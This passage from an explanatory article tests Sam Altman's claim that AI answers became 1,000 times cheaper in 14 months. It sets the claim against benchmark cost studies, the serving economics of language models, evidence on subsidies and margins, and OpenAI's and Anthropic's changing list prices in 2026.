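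If a GPQA question is 250 tokens long, $0.0004 at the July prices buys the question and about 290 tokens of output, enough for a short piece of reasoning. At the June prices, it buys the question and only 25 tokens of output, barely a sentence. A score of 75 percent on graduate-level science with so little reasoning is hard to believe. The dates also fit the price cut, since 30 July 2026 is one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025.

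Without the cut, the same answers would have cost five times as much, and the fall would have been 145-fold. The table shows how these details change the result. The last column gives the size of each fall over 14 months at the same pace.

| Reading of the example | Fall | Period | Same pace over 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Epoch published it | 725-fold | 18 months | About 170-fold |
| With Luna's original price | 145-fold | 17 months | About 60-fold |
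| With the full o3, released in April 2025 | 725-fold | About 15.5 months | About 380-fold |

If the starting model was o3-mini and its cost was nearer the 2 cents that Erol and colleagues measured on AIME mathematics problems, the fall would be only about 50-fold. GPQA questions differ from AIME problems, so this only roughly indicates how much the estimate depends on the 30-cent starting cost.

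Prices have fallen again since. Woolf lists GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 22 September 2026, at $0.10 and $0.50. If it reaches the same score with the same number of tokens, the price would have fallen more than 1,000-fold in the almost 20 months from January 2025 to its release.

The example also extends well past February 2026, when Altman spoke in New Delhi. Luna did not exist then, so he couldn't have used it as evidence.

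### List prices and market averages

Altman's number looks much less typical when compared with companies' list prices. Du assembled list prices from 2020 to 2026, without adjusting for quality, and found a 600-fold fall, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. The annual fall was about fourfold. This comparison sets the leading model of 2020 against one of the cheapest of 2025, though the newer model is also far more capable.

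Du then divides the market into three tiers by input price. Prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier (below 50 cents per million tokens) and every 1.55 years in the middle tier (50 cents to $5). Flagship prices (above $5) showed almost no trend, and the fitted curve explains only 3 percent of their variation. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which entered the market at much higher prices than other models.

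The tiers make the declines look smaller than they were. By definition, no flagship price can drop below $5, so when a company replaces a $6 model with an equally good one for $3, the new model belongs to the middle tier and the cut doesn't count as a fall in flagship prices. Even in the other two tiers, the curves fit loosely, explaining 19 and 31 percent of the variation. Du's half-lives usefully describe the price list, but they don't measure the cost of getting the same answer.

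Zhu adjusted for quality differently from Epoch, combining 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed across the whole market, not just for the cheapest seller. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40 percent per year, or 1.7-fold. The margin of error is wide, from 10 to 59 percent. Prices of individual models, followed from month to month, fell by only 7 percent per year.

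Companies rarely lower the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at a similar price, so an index that follows existing models doesn't capture the improvement. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall.

The estimates of 1.7-fold and 13-fold per year can both be right because they use different methods. Epoch's estimate assumes a customer who always switches to the cheapest way of reaching a given score, while Zhu averages over everything on sale, including models that no bargain hunter would choose. Epoch also counts savings from using fewer tokens, which Zhu's main index leaves out.

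Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but could not tell whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. They covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of cheapest options, so Zhu concludes that the data can't test Epoch's 13-fold rate.

### The claim on the same scale

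A 1,000-fold price fall in 14 months is equivalent to a 373-fold fall per year, or a 77 percent fall per quarter. The next table compares that with the measured rates. It assumes each rate stays constant, which favors the fastest ones.

| What became cheaper | Fall per year | Fall over 14 months | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting an answer (Altman) | 373-fold | 1,000-fold | 1.4 months |
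| Fastest benchmark level, 2025 study (Epoch AI) | 900-fold | 2,800-fold | 1.2 months |
| A newly reached level (Roodman and Bye) | 75-fold | 154-fold | 1.9 months |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | 74-fold | 2.3 months |
| Average of five benchmarks (Roodman) | 13-fold | 20-fold | 3.2 months |
| Slowest benchmark level, 2025 study (Epoch AI) | 9-fold | 13-fold | 3.8 months |
| A level two years old (Roodman and Bye) | 4.7-fold | 6-fold | 5.4 months |
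| Economy-tier list prices (Du) | 1.9-fold | 2.1-fold | 13 months |
| A given capability, whole market (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 16 months |

Altman's figure is 50 times larger than the fall that Epoch's average rate of 13-fold per year would produce over the same period. At that rate, a 1,000-fold fall would take two years and eight months. The study by Gundlach and colleagues gives a slower headline rate of 5- to 10-fold per year.

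Only the fastest rate in Epoch's 2025 study exceeds Altman's claim, and the 2,800-fold figure in that row is extrapolated from seven months of prices. Prices have fallen as fast as Altman claims over shorter periods, but sustaining that pace for more than a year is difficult. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports that performance equal to GPT-5.4's became 13 times cheaper in four months, compared with about seven times at Altman's pace.

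Altman's March wording is easier to defend because he admitted that the period might have been longer. The o1 preview came out in September 2024, 18 months before the March speech. If prices for newly reached levels kept falling at the measured rate of 75-fold a year, they would have fallen about 650-fold in that time, which is within a factor of two of his claim.

### What kind of task could become 1,000 times cheaper

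A 1,000-fold drop would require a task that models had only just learned to do at the start of the period. The first model to succeed would have to be expensive, and by the end a small, cheap model would have to succeed with much less reasoning. Mathematics is a better candidate than chess puzzles. The answer should also be short and definite, so that the cheap model's is worth as much as the expensive one's.

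Ordinary conversation met most of these conditions in 2023 and 2024. Latent Space published a chart showing that GPT-4-level performance became 1,000 times cheaper in 18 months. The chart measured performance by ratings in LMSys's Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. In Epoch's data, the price for the same rating fell from $37.50 to 7 cents in just under 19 months, or about 540-fold. The two figures differ by nearly a factor of two, perhaps because they use different models or prices, but prices clearly fell several hundredfold.

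A 1,000-fold fall in cost is more likely on a single problem than on a whole benchmark, because a benchmark's average covers hundreds of questions, including many whose cost fell by less. Altman's March comparison involved one problem.

Random variation between runs can add to the effect. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Zou, 2026) found that reasoning models used up to 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens on one run of a question as on another. If a newer model is really 150 times cheaper on some problem, someone who compares an unusually long run of the old model with an unusually short run of the new one could easily measure a 1,000-fold drop. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this deliberately, but a comparison based on a few runs of one problem would be vulnerable to this error.

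None of this would help a customer predict next year's bill. Most customers' work includes many tasks that older models could already do, and the price of an old ability falls slowly. Epoch's method also assumes that customers move to the cheapest adequate model every month, which they don't. Woolf cites data from Vercel, a company that routes requests to many AI providers, on what its customers paid per token. By October 2026 the average had fallen to 43 percent of its April level. That is a 2.3-fold fall in six months, or roughly fivefold per year, which is faster than for nearly any other product but far less than 373-fold.

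Customers also can't rely on list prices to find the cheapest model. Zou compared eight reasoning models on 12 kinds of task and found that in 32 percent of pairings, the model with the lower list price cost more to use. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had a list price 80 percent below GPT-5.4's but cost 38 percent more across all the tasks, mainly because models differ widely in how many reasoning tokens and steps they use.

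### Objections to benchmark prices

As with ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark questions may have leaked into the models' training data. The price of an ability would then appear to have fallen faster than it has.

Zhu looked for signs of this by checking whether models from different years did better or worse on a benchmark than their other results would predict. Six of the nine benchmarks that allowed the test showed such differences. Without those six, the estimated annual price decline shrank from 53 to 30 percent under one statistical method and from 40 to 29 percent under the study's main method, though the second change was within the margin of error.

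The pattern is consistent with leaked questions but doesn't prove a leak, since newer models differ from older ones in many other ways. Removing the suspect benchmarks barely changed the ranking of the models, but it did change the estimated gaps between them, and a price trend depends on those gaps. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of price decline.

Leaked answers would distort Epoch's GPQA example only if they helped Luna more than they helped the 2025 model, which outsiders can't easily check. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun to review the quality of widely used benchmarks.

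A cheap model may also match an expensive one on a test but do worse at real work. Woolf, who uses these models for programming, writes that Anthropic's Opus 5 beat the much larger Fable 5 on some benchmarks, but that users' experience was more mixed. A multiple-choice science test provides little evidence of whether a model can follow long instructions or recover from its own mistakes. Overall, though, Woolf thinks the price cuts of summer and autumn 2026 did not reduce quality.

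The costs of real work can also break down differently from those of a benchmark. A GPQA question involves a short prompt and one answer, while a coding agent sends the model the whole session history at every step. Woolf estimates that cached input accounts for 96 to 99 percent of the agent's token spending. The cost of such work therefore depends mostly on the price of cached tokens, which hardly affects the cost of a science question. That price can also fall quickly, so benchmark prices aren't always too optimistic. OpenAI's price per million cached tokens fell fivefold in three months, from 50 cents for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to 10 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol in September.

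In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr raised the problem of subsidies. Investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so a price may fall because the seller is willing to lose more money. Customers benefit either way, but a subsidized price would be poor evidence for Altman's claim that models now do far more work with the same amount of electricity.

Another reader argued that a benchmark measures only the price of "cognition", and that the full price, including retries and human approval, would fall much more slowly than 13-fold per year. Christian Catalini, quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), similarly argues that AI in general has greatly reduced the cost of generating things but not the cost of verifying them. He thinks this is why the first successful AI products were chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, whose output a user can judge by reading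 it, looking at it or running a test.

A benchmark has an answer key, so checking the model's work costs almost nothing. Some commercial tasks are similar, such as writing a program that has to pass automated tests, and the customer's total cost for these can fall as the model's price falls.

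## Why the same answer gets cheaper

The price per token combines the provider's serving cost with its markup. Separating the two shows everything that can make a correct answer cheaper:

cost per correct answer = tokens × serving cost per token × markup ÷ chance of success

The markup is the price divided by the serving cost. At a markup of 1 the provider breaks even on serving, and below 1 it loses money on every token.

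Most of the engineering goes into lowering the serving cost per token. Companies such as OpenAI don't disclose this cost, but Erdil (2025) estimated it from chip and model specifications in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, an Epoch AI paper.

### Why memory sets the cost of a token

A language model is a large collection of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, a chip has to read the parameters from its memory and perform about two arithmetic operations with each of them. It can do the reading and the arithmetic at the same time, so producing a token takes as long as the slower task.

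A provider can also process many users' requests together, which engineers call batching. The chip reads the parameters once for the whole batch but does the arithmetic separately for each user. In Erdil's simplest case, with short conversations and a model that fits on one chip, the time works out as follows:

chip time per token = the larger of [model size ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)] and [2 × parameters ÷ arithmetic speed]

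Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H100 reads 3.3 trillion bytes per second and performs about a thousand trillion operations per second. Erdil assumes it rents for $2 an hour. A model with 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 16 billion bytes. The table applies the formula to this model.

| Users in the batch | Memory time per token | Arithmetic time per token | Cost per million tokens |
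|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,850 microseconds | 16 microseconds | $2.69 |
| 10 | 485 microseconds | 16 microseconds | $0.27 |
| 100 | 48 microseconds | 16 microseconds | $0.027 |
| 303 | 16 microseconds | 16 microseconds | $0.009 |
| 1,000 | 5 microseconds | 16 microseconds | $0.009 |

With a single user, the chip spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. Serving about 300 users in one batch makes each token about 300 times cheaper, with no change to the model. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and a larger batch only makes everyone wait longer. A provider that already fills its batches can't get this saving again.

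In practice, tokens cost far more than a cent per million because large models need several chips that must exchange data, and users want quick replies. In Erdil's full model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 costs $0.70 per million tokens at a commercially sensible speed. It would cost about $0.11 if the chips spent all their time on arithmetic.

The same bottleneck explains why output costs more than input. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) notes that Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and that OpenAI charges six times as much on Sol and Luna.

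### Smaller models and partly used ones

A smaller model reads less memory and does less arithmetic for each token. According to Erdil, the hosting company Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens in 2024 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 20 cents for the 8-billion-parameter version. If better training lets a small model match an older large one, the customer saves that difference.

Something like this happened twice in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10, and Woolf found the two models comparable in use. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three weeks after Fable 5.1, at 40 percent of Fable's input and output prices, and Woolf rates Opus 5.5 higher. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 takes less compute to serve than Opus 5. The companies don't publish the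 sizes of these models, so the fivefold and 2.5-fold price differences could also come from better serving software or lower profit margins.

Distillation is one way to make a small model perform like a large one. Gundlach and colleagues count it as part of algorithmic progress but do not estimate its share. They suspect distillation helps explain why prices fall fastest at high levels of performance.

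Another approach is to keep the model large but use only part of it for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into sections called experts and sends each token through a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic per token, but the saving in memory reads shrinks as the batch grows, because different users' tokens use different experts. Suppose each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random. By Erdil's formula, the chip must read an eighth of the experts for a single token, about two-thirds for a batch of eight, and about 99 percent for a batch of 32. The design therefore works best for a provider with enough users to spread each read of the whole model over many tokens.

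Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts designs offered many of the best combinations of price and score at moderate and high cost. "Dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, were still the best value at the lowest scores, but they stopped improving at about 60 percent on GPQA Diamond. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so some of their advantage may come from better data or training.

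### Serving the same model for less

Providers can store each parameter with fewer bits, so the chip has less to read. Erdil estimated that reducing Llama 3 70B from 16 bits per parameter to 8 lowers its cost from $0.70 to $0.37 per million tokens, and that 4 bits lowers it to $0.23. Its speed also rises from 83 to 122 tokens per second. These estimates leave out any loss of quality from rounding the parameters. If the rounded model fails more often, the customer loses some of the threefold saving by paying for repeated attempts.

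Speculative decoding has no such drawback. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single pass. The check takes little longer than generating one token, since the chip reads the large model's parameters once in either case. The large model accepts or rejects each drafted token according to how likely it was to generate that token itself. At the first rejection, it replaces the rejected token with its own and discards the rest of the draft. The acceptance rule gives the answers exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had generated them alone.

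Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent among Llama models. At 80 percent, a four-token draft yields about three tokens per pass. After accounting for the drafting itself, the estimated speed at a given cost per token rose by 66 percent for Llama 3 70B and doubled for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

OpenAI already used speculative decoding and was still improving it in 2026. Friar wrote in the July essay that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped engineers improve it enough to make token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. The model also contributed to the software work behind the 20 percent cut in serving costs. OpenAI gives no starting date for either figure. If the 20 percent doesn't already include the gain from speculative decoding, the two together made each token about 1.4 times cheaper to serve. Reaching 1,000-fold would take about 19 improvements of that size.

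Long conversations raise the cost of an answer in a different way. To write each token, a model has to use all the earlier ones. The chip keeps intermediate results for those tokens in the key-value cache, which avoids recalculating them at each step, but it still has to read the cache each time. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, because every user has a different conversation.

Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, which stores about 360 kilobytes of data for each token of the conversation. After 100,000 tokens, the chip has to read 36 gigabytes of stored data to produce each new token, and this reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the data to about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading it for a conversation of the same length costs about a sixth as much.

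A provider can also keep the store between requests, which is why cached input is much cheaper than new input. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 kept the $10 and $50 prices of Fable 5, but its price for cached input fell from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. Coding agents resend so much text that, by Woolf's estimate, this cut lowered the cost of using the model by 70 to 75 percent.

Shorter reasoning uses fewer tokens, and the customer's bill falls in proportion. The provider's costs can fall further, because the model reads stored data about earlier tokens each time it generates a new one, and that data grows as the reasoning gets longer. If the prompt is short, generating 2,000 tokens instead of 20,000 reduces the total amount of stored data read about 100-fold.

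Newer chips help too. Erdil estimated that each new generation of Nvidia chips generates tokens about 25 percent faster at the same cost per token, with half as many chips. But the price of computing power was rising in 2026, toward $25 to $40 per watt according to *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026), so cheaper computing power can't explain the large price cuts of that summer and autumn.

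Competition reduces the markup. Woolf points out that programmers can try a rival's model by changing one setting, and that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have been responding to each other's price cuts. Both companies released cheaper models on 22 September. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models hold prices down even if few customers choose them, because the large companies have to compete with them on price.

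### How moderate gains multiply

The terms in the formula multiply, so several moderate gains can produce a very large one. Suppose a new model writes a quarter as many tokens, succeeds every time instead of one time in four, and has a quarter of the parameters. Better chips and software then cut the remaining serving cost fourfold, and the provider cuts its markup fourfold. Together, these five independent gains would make the answer 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 times cheaper.

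In practice the gains overlap. Batching and speculative decoding, for example, both use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle while the chip waits for memory. In the 8-billion-parameter example, a batch of 303 users keeps the chip fully busy. If the chip checks four drafted tokens for each user, 76 users are enough, and a larger batch would save little more.

Erdil's results for Llama 3.1 405B show the same overlap. With speculative decoding, the most attractive batch size for a provider fell from 80 to 26. Customers got their tokens twice as fast, but the cost per million tokens rose from $6.54 to $7.33 because the provider used the whole gain, and a little more, to increase speed.

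Many improvements also apply to only part of the cost. Faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends reading memory, and cheaper output doesn't reduce the cost of a long prompt. If a fourfold gain affects 80 percent of the cost, the total falls only 2.5-fold. Five such gains would reduce the total about 98-fold, compared with 1,024-fold if each applied to the whole cost.

Some of the terms also have limits. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, and a provider can't keep selling at a loss forever.

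### What the MIT study found

Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to measure how much of the fall in prices came from technology and how much from competition. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks AI models, and used the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the full cost of running a benchmark, including reasoning.

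The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, mock AIME mathematics papers, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. GPQA had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, while SWE-bench had only 21 prices for 19 models.

For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

log(cost) = constant + a × score + b × time

The coefficient *b* measures how fast the cost changes at a constant score. The equation uses a transformed score because improving from 90 to 95 percent is harder than improving from 50 to 55. The main analysis excludes any model released after one that was both cheaper and higher-scoring, since a customer looking for value would not choose it.

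The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA, 11.7-fold on AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench. These results underlie the study's headline rate of 5- to 10-fold a year. The 90 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 2.4- to 11.5-fold for GPQA and from 5.3- to 26-fold for AIME. The SWE-bench data are so sparse that they are consistent with no fall in cost.

The researchers repeated the analysis with only open-weight models to remove the effect of competition. Those prices fell 4.6-fold per year on GPQA and 4.7-fold on AIME. They then divided these rates by the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the same chip performance gets 30 percent cheaper each year. This left a little over threefold a year as the contribution of algorithms.

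The table breaks down the annual fall by cause. The competition row is the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight models.

| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| All causes | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

At these rates, a given score gets about 7 times cheaper over 14 months on the science test and about 18 times cheaper on the mathematics test, both far short of 1,000. If Altman meant serving costs, the competition row wouldn't count either.

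"Algorithms" here covers everything left over, from distillation to better serving software. The threefold estimate also depends on which models are counted. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, the contribution of algorithms dropped to 1.9-fold on AIME. On GPQA it fell below 1, meaning a given score had become slightly more expensive after the hardware adjustment. They suspect that many developers had goals other than a low benchmark cost, such as speed.

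For support, they cite an experiment that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, the annual rate is about 1.8-fold, so the experiment is weaker support for a threefold annual rate than it first appears.

The study's rates are much lower than most of those in Epoch's 2025 study, which went up to 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, left out the period before April 2024, which may have been unusual, and had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Epoch's later average of 13-fold a year is much closer to their results.

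They also found that the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the price of any given score fell. Newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. In the paper's example, the price of inference falls tenfold, but one more percentage point on a test takes 100 times as much inference, so the record score becomes ten times more expensive. The range of 3 to 18 is rough because only five to seven models set a record on each benchmark during the period.

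Part of the apparent progress therefore came from spending more. At a fixed cost, scores on GPQA rose about half as fast as record scores. Cost mattered much less on AIME and SWE-bench, where record scores rose 14 and 12 percent faster than scores adjusted for cost. On AIME, models within a ten-cent budget scored about as well as models within a one-dollar budget had three months earlier.

A customer who always wants the best model can pay more over time, even though the same answer costs much less than it did last year. Average spending on running the benchmarks stayed level or rose over the period, and some models cost thousands of dollars to test on SWE-bench.

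### Whether investors are paying for the low prices

The losses that raised suspicions of subsidized prices are large. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that Anthropic's operating loss that year was more than $8 billion.

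Those losses include spending on research and on training new models, so they don't show that either company sold answers below cost.

Even if a company does subsidize its answers, its price falls faster than its cost only if the subsidy grows. If it always sells at half its serving cost, price and cost fall by the same factor. If it starts by charging twice its cost and ends by charging half, the price falls by four times the factor that the cost does, which could turn a 250-fold technical improvement into a 1,000-fold price cut. Another fourfold boost would require the company to charge an eighth of its cost. A growing subsidy could therefore explain part of a 1,000-fold fall but not most of it. If Altman meant OpenAI's serving cost, a subsidy could not have inflated his figure.

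The best recent evidence on margins comes from Anthropic, which published its accounts before its stock market listing in November 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, the company took in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025. In the June quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08. That spending includes compute for training new models as well as for serving customers, so revenue in the June quarter was more than twice the cost of the compute that produced customers' answers. The company also made its first operating profit that quarter (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*).

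The ratio fell to 1.72 in the following quarter, which Anthropic blamed mainly on $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Sacra, a research firm, warns that the ratio is not a gross margin, because it includes compute unrelated to serving customers and omits some other business costs. The improvement since early 2025 may also owe as much to spreading training costs over more customers as to cheaper serving.

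Anthropic has used little of its investors' money so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its total spending, including research, has therefore exceeded its income by about $10 billion, less than its revenue in the June quarter alone.

This is strong evidence that Anthropic's prices in 2026 covered its serving costs on average. It is weaker evidence about individual models, since a company can lose money on a cheap one and make it back on the rest. We can also infer little from it about OpenAI, or about the 14 months before Altman's visit to New Delhi.

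OpenAI's recent pricing gives more reason for suspicion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes deep discounts that OpenAI gave customers such as the software company Replit while competing with Anthropic. The savings that Friar reported explain a factor of about 1.4 in July's fivefold cut to Luna's price, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for other technical gains and a lower markup. PitchBook argues that a price cut without better hardware or fuller use of the chips has to come out of the seller's margin.

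Competition probably forced much of the Luna price cut. Woolf observes that on OpenAI's chart of quality against cost, Luna at its original price would have lost to DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The new price wasn't necessarily below cost, because DeepSeek had been selling another model, V4 Flash, for even less since April. V4 Flash cost 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, compared with 20 cents and $1.20 for Luna after the cut. But DeepSeek could be subsidizing its prices, and the two models may differ in size.

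Independent hosts of open-weight models provide a better check, since competition keeps their prices close to their costs. Erdil compared the prices of two Llama models in 2024 with the estimated cost of renting the chips to run them. The hosts seemed to charge more than the rent but less than twice as much, which left room for a modest profit and showed no sign of a large subsidy.

Data on two models from 2024 can't show what hosts earn today, but the longer trend also suggests that subsidies don't explain the falling prices. In the MIT study, the price of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell more than fourfold a year. For subsidies to produce that trend, many competing hosts would have had to multiply their losses every year. Better technology and cheaper hardware are a much more plausible explanation.

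Prices could still be subsidized further up the supply chain if the companies that rent out chips charge too little. Tunguz estimates that these companies earn 28 percent of the AI industry's gross profit and that companies selling inference earn 24 percent, but both shares are before depreciation, the chips' loss of value as they age. If chips become obsolete sooner than their owners expect, rents that look profitable today will turn out to have been too low, and so will some of the prices that inference providers based on them.

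## Whether prices will keep falling while spending rises

If better technology and cheaper hardware account for most of the past fall in prices, prices should be able to fall further, and Altman predicted in New Delhi that they would. According to Das, he told the press roundtable that AI could become "absolutely cheaper for India to use at scale", but he gave no number or date and didn't say whether he meant the price of a token or of an answer.

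Altman made a bolder claim in July 2025, when he said it looked as if OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter" (Fortune, 2025). The phrase comes from a 1954 forecast about nuclear electricity, but utilities still meter it.

Statements like these are unlikely to prove wrong unless prices stop falling altogether. Altman's most recent forecast with a number in it dates from February 2025.

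### The tenfold rule

Outlook Business' *Sam Altman In India* reported that Altman, visiting Delhi that month, expected the cost of AI to fall tenfold in a year. Within days he published an essay, *Three Observations*, in which he described as an established pattern that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. He called this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he described as a doubling every 18 months.

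Over 14 months, the tenfold rule gives:

fall = 10^(14/12) ≈ 14.7

Under Altman's own rule, the fall would be about 15-fold, so the New Delhi figure is 68 times larger than the rule implies. A 1,000-fold fall would take three years at that rate. He has not publicly reconciled the two figures. The most likely explanation is that they measure different things. "A given level of AI" covers everything a model of that standard can do, while his March comparison concerned one hard problem.

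The rule was a good forecast for the following year. Roodman found an average price decline of 13-fold per year since 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues found 5- to 10-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found that the best models can get more expensive to run while reaching any given score gets cheaper. Another observation in the essay helps explain why. Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence multiplies the resources needed by the same factor. Some of those resources go to training, so the cost of an answer need not rise by as much.

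### The 150-fold example

Altman illustrated the tenfold rule by saying, in a passage Willison quotes, that the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024. Outlook Business' *AI Usage Cost Falls 10x Every 12 Months* repeated the figure, but the list prices of the time don't support it for GPT-4o.

| Model | Released | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 |
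|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6-fold input, 4-fold output |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200-fold input, 100-fold output |

Epoch AI's GPT-4 price of $37.50 assumes three input tokens for every output token. On the same mix, the price fell fivefold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and 143-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini. Altman almost certainly had the mini model in mind or confused the two. Whether that is a fair comparison depends on the task. The saving was real for customers whose work GPT-4o mini did as well as GPT-4.

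Neither version fits the rule it was meant to illustrate. A 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 43-fold per year, and a fivefold fall in 14 months is about fourfold per year.

### Prices after February 2026

OpenAI's list prices rose in March 2026, weeks after the New Delhi roundtable, when it released GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, up from $1.75 and $14 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI said the higher price reflected the model's improved abilities, and that many tasks would need fewer tokens. To break even, a customer who pays mostly for output would need GPT-5.4 to use 7 percent fewer tokens, while one who pays mostly for input would need it to use 30 percent fewer.

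Some customers could save that much. An agent with many software tools normally sends the model a description of every tool with each request, which can take tens of thousands of tokens. GPT-5.4 can instead look up a tool's description only when it needs that tool. In OpenAI's test on 250 tasks, this reduced total token use by 47 percent with the same accuracy.

Prices for OpenAI's small models rose more steeply. GPT-5.4 mini cost $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, up from $0.25 and $2 for GPT-5 mini. The Decoder's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.4 mini and nano* put the largest increase among the small models at fourfold.

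In April OpenAI doubled the price of its main model again, charging $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5. In a statement quoted by 9to5Mac, it defended the increase by calling the model "both more intelligent and much more token efficient". Independent measurements partly support this. According to The Decoder (2026), Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 cost about 20 percent more to use than GPT-5.4. Since the price per token had doubled, GPT-5.5 must have used roughly 40 percent fewer tokens per task.

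OpenAI's price list in spring 2026 seemed to contradict Altman's prediction, but the company began cutting prices that summer. In June it released GPT-5.6 in three sizes, with the largest, Sol, at the same price as GPT-5.5. The middle model, Terra, cost half as much as GPT-5.5 and performed comparably, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of the smallest model, Luna, by 80 percent and Terra by 20 percent. It kept Sol's standard price unchanged and offered a mode up to 2.5 times faster for twice the price.

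Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the July cuts to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models. Three weeks later, OpenAI also cut the price of Sol, the top model in the range, to $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) described this as promotional pricing through at least 21 November. Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) cited growing competition from Anthropic as well as from Chinese models.

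Sol remained OpenAI's best model for less than two weeks after that. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. In November it replaced that model with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists at $8 and $40. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for Anthropic's top model, also down from $10 and $50.

The table follows OpenAI's leading general-purpose model, leaving out the more expensive "Pro" versions. The last column shows the monthly cost of 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens.

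| Date | Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14 | $45.50 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15 | $55 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $110 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $110 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotional price | $4 | $20 | $80 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $200 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $160 |

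A customer who always used the newest model and kept token use constant would have seen their bill rise 3.5-fold in less than a year.

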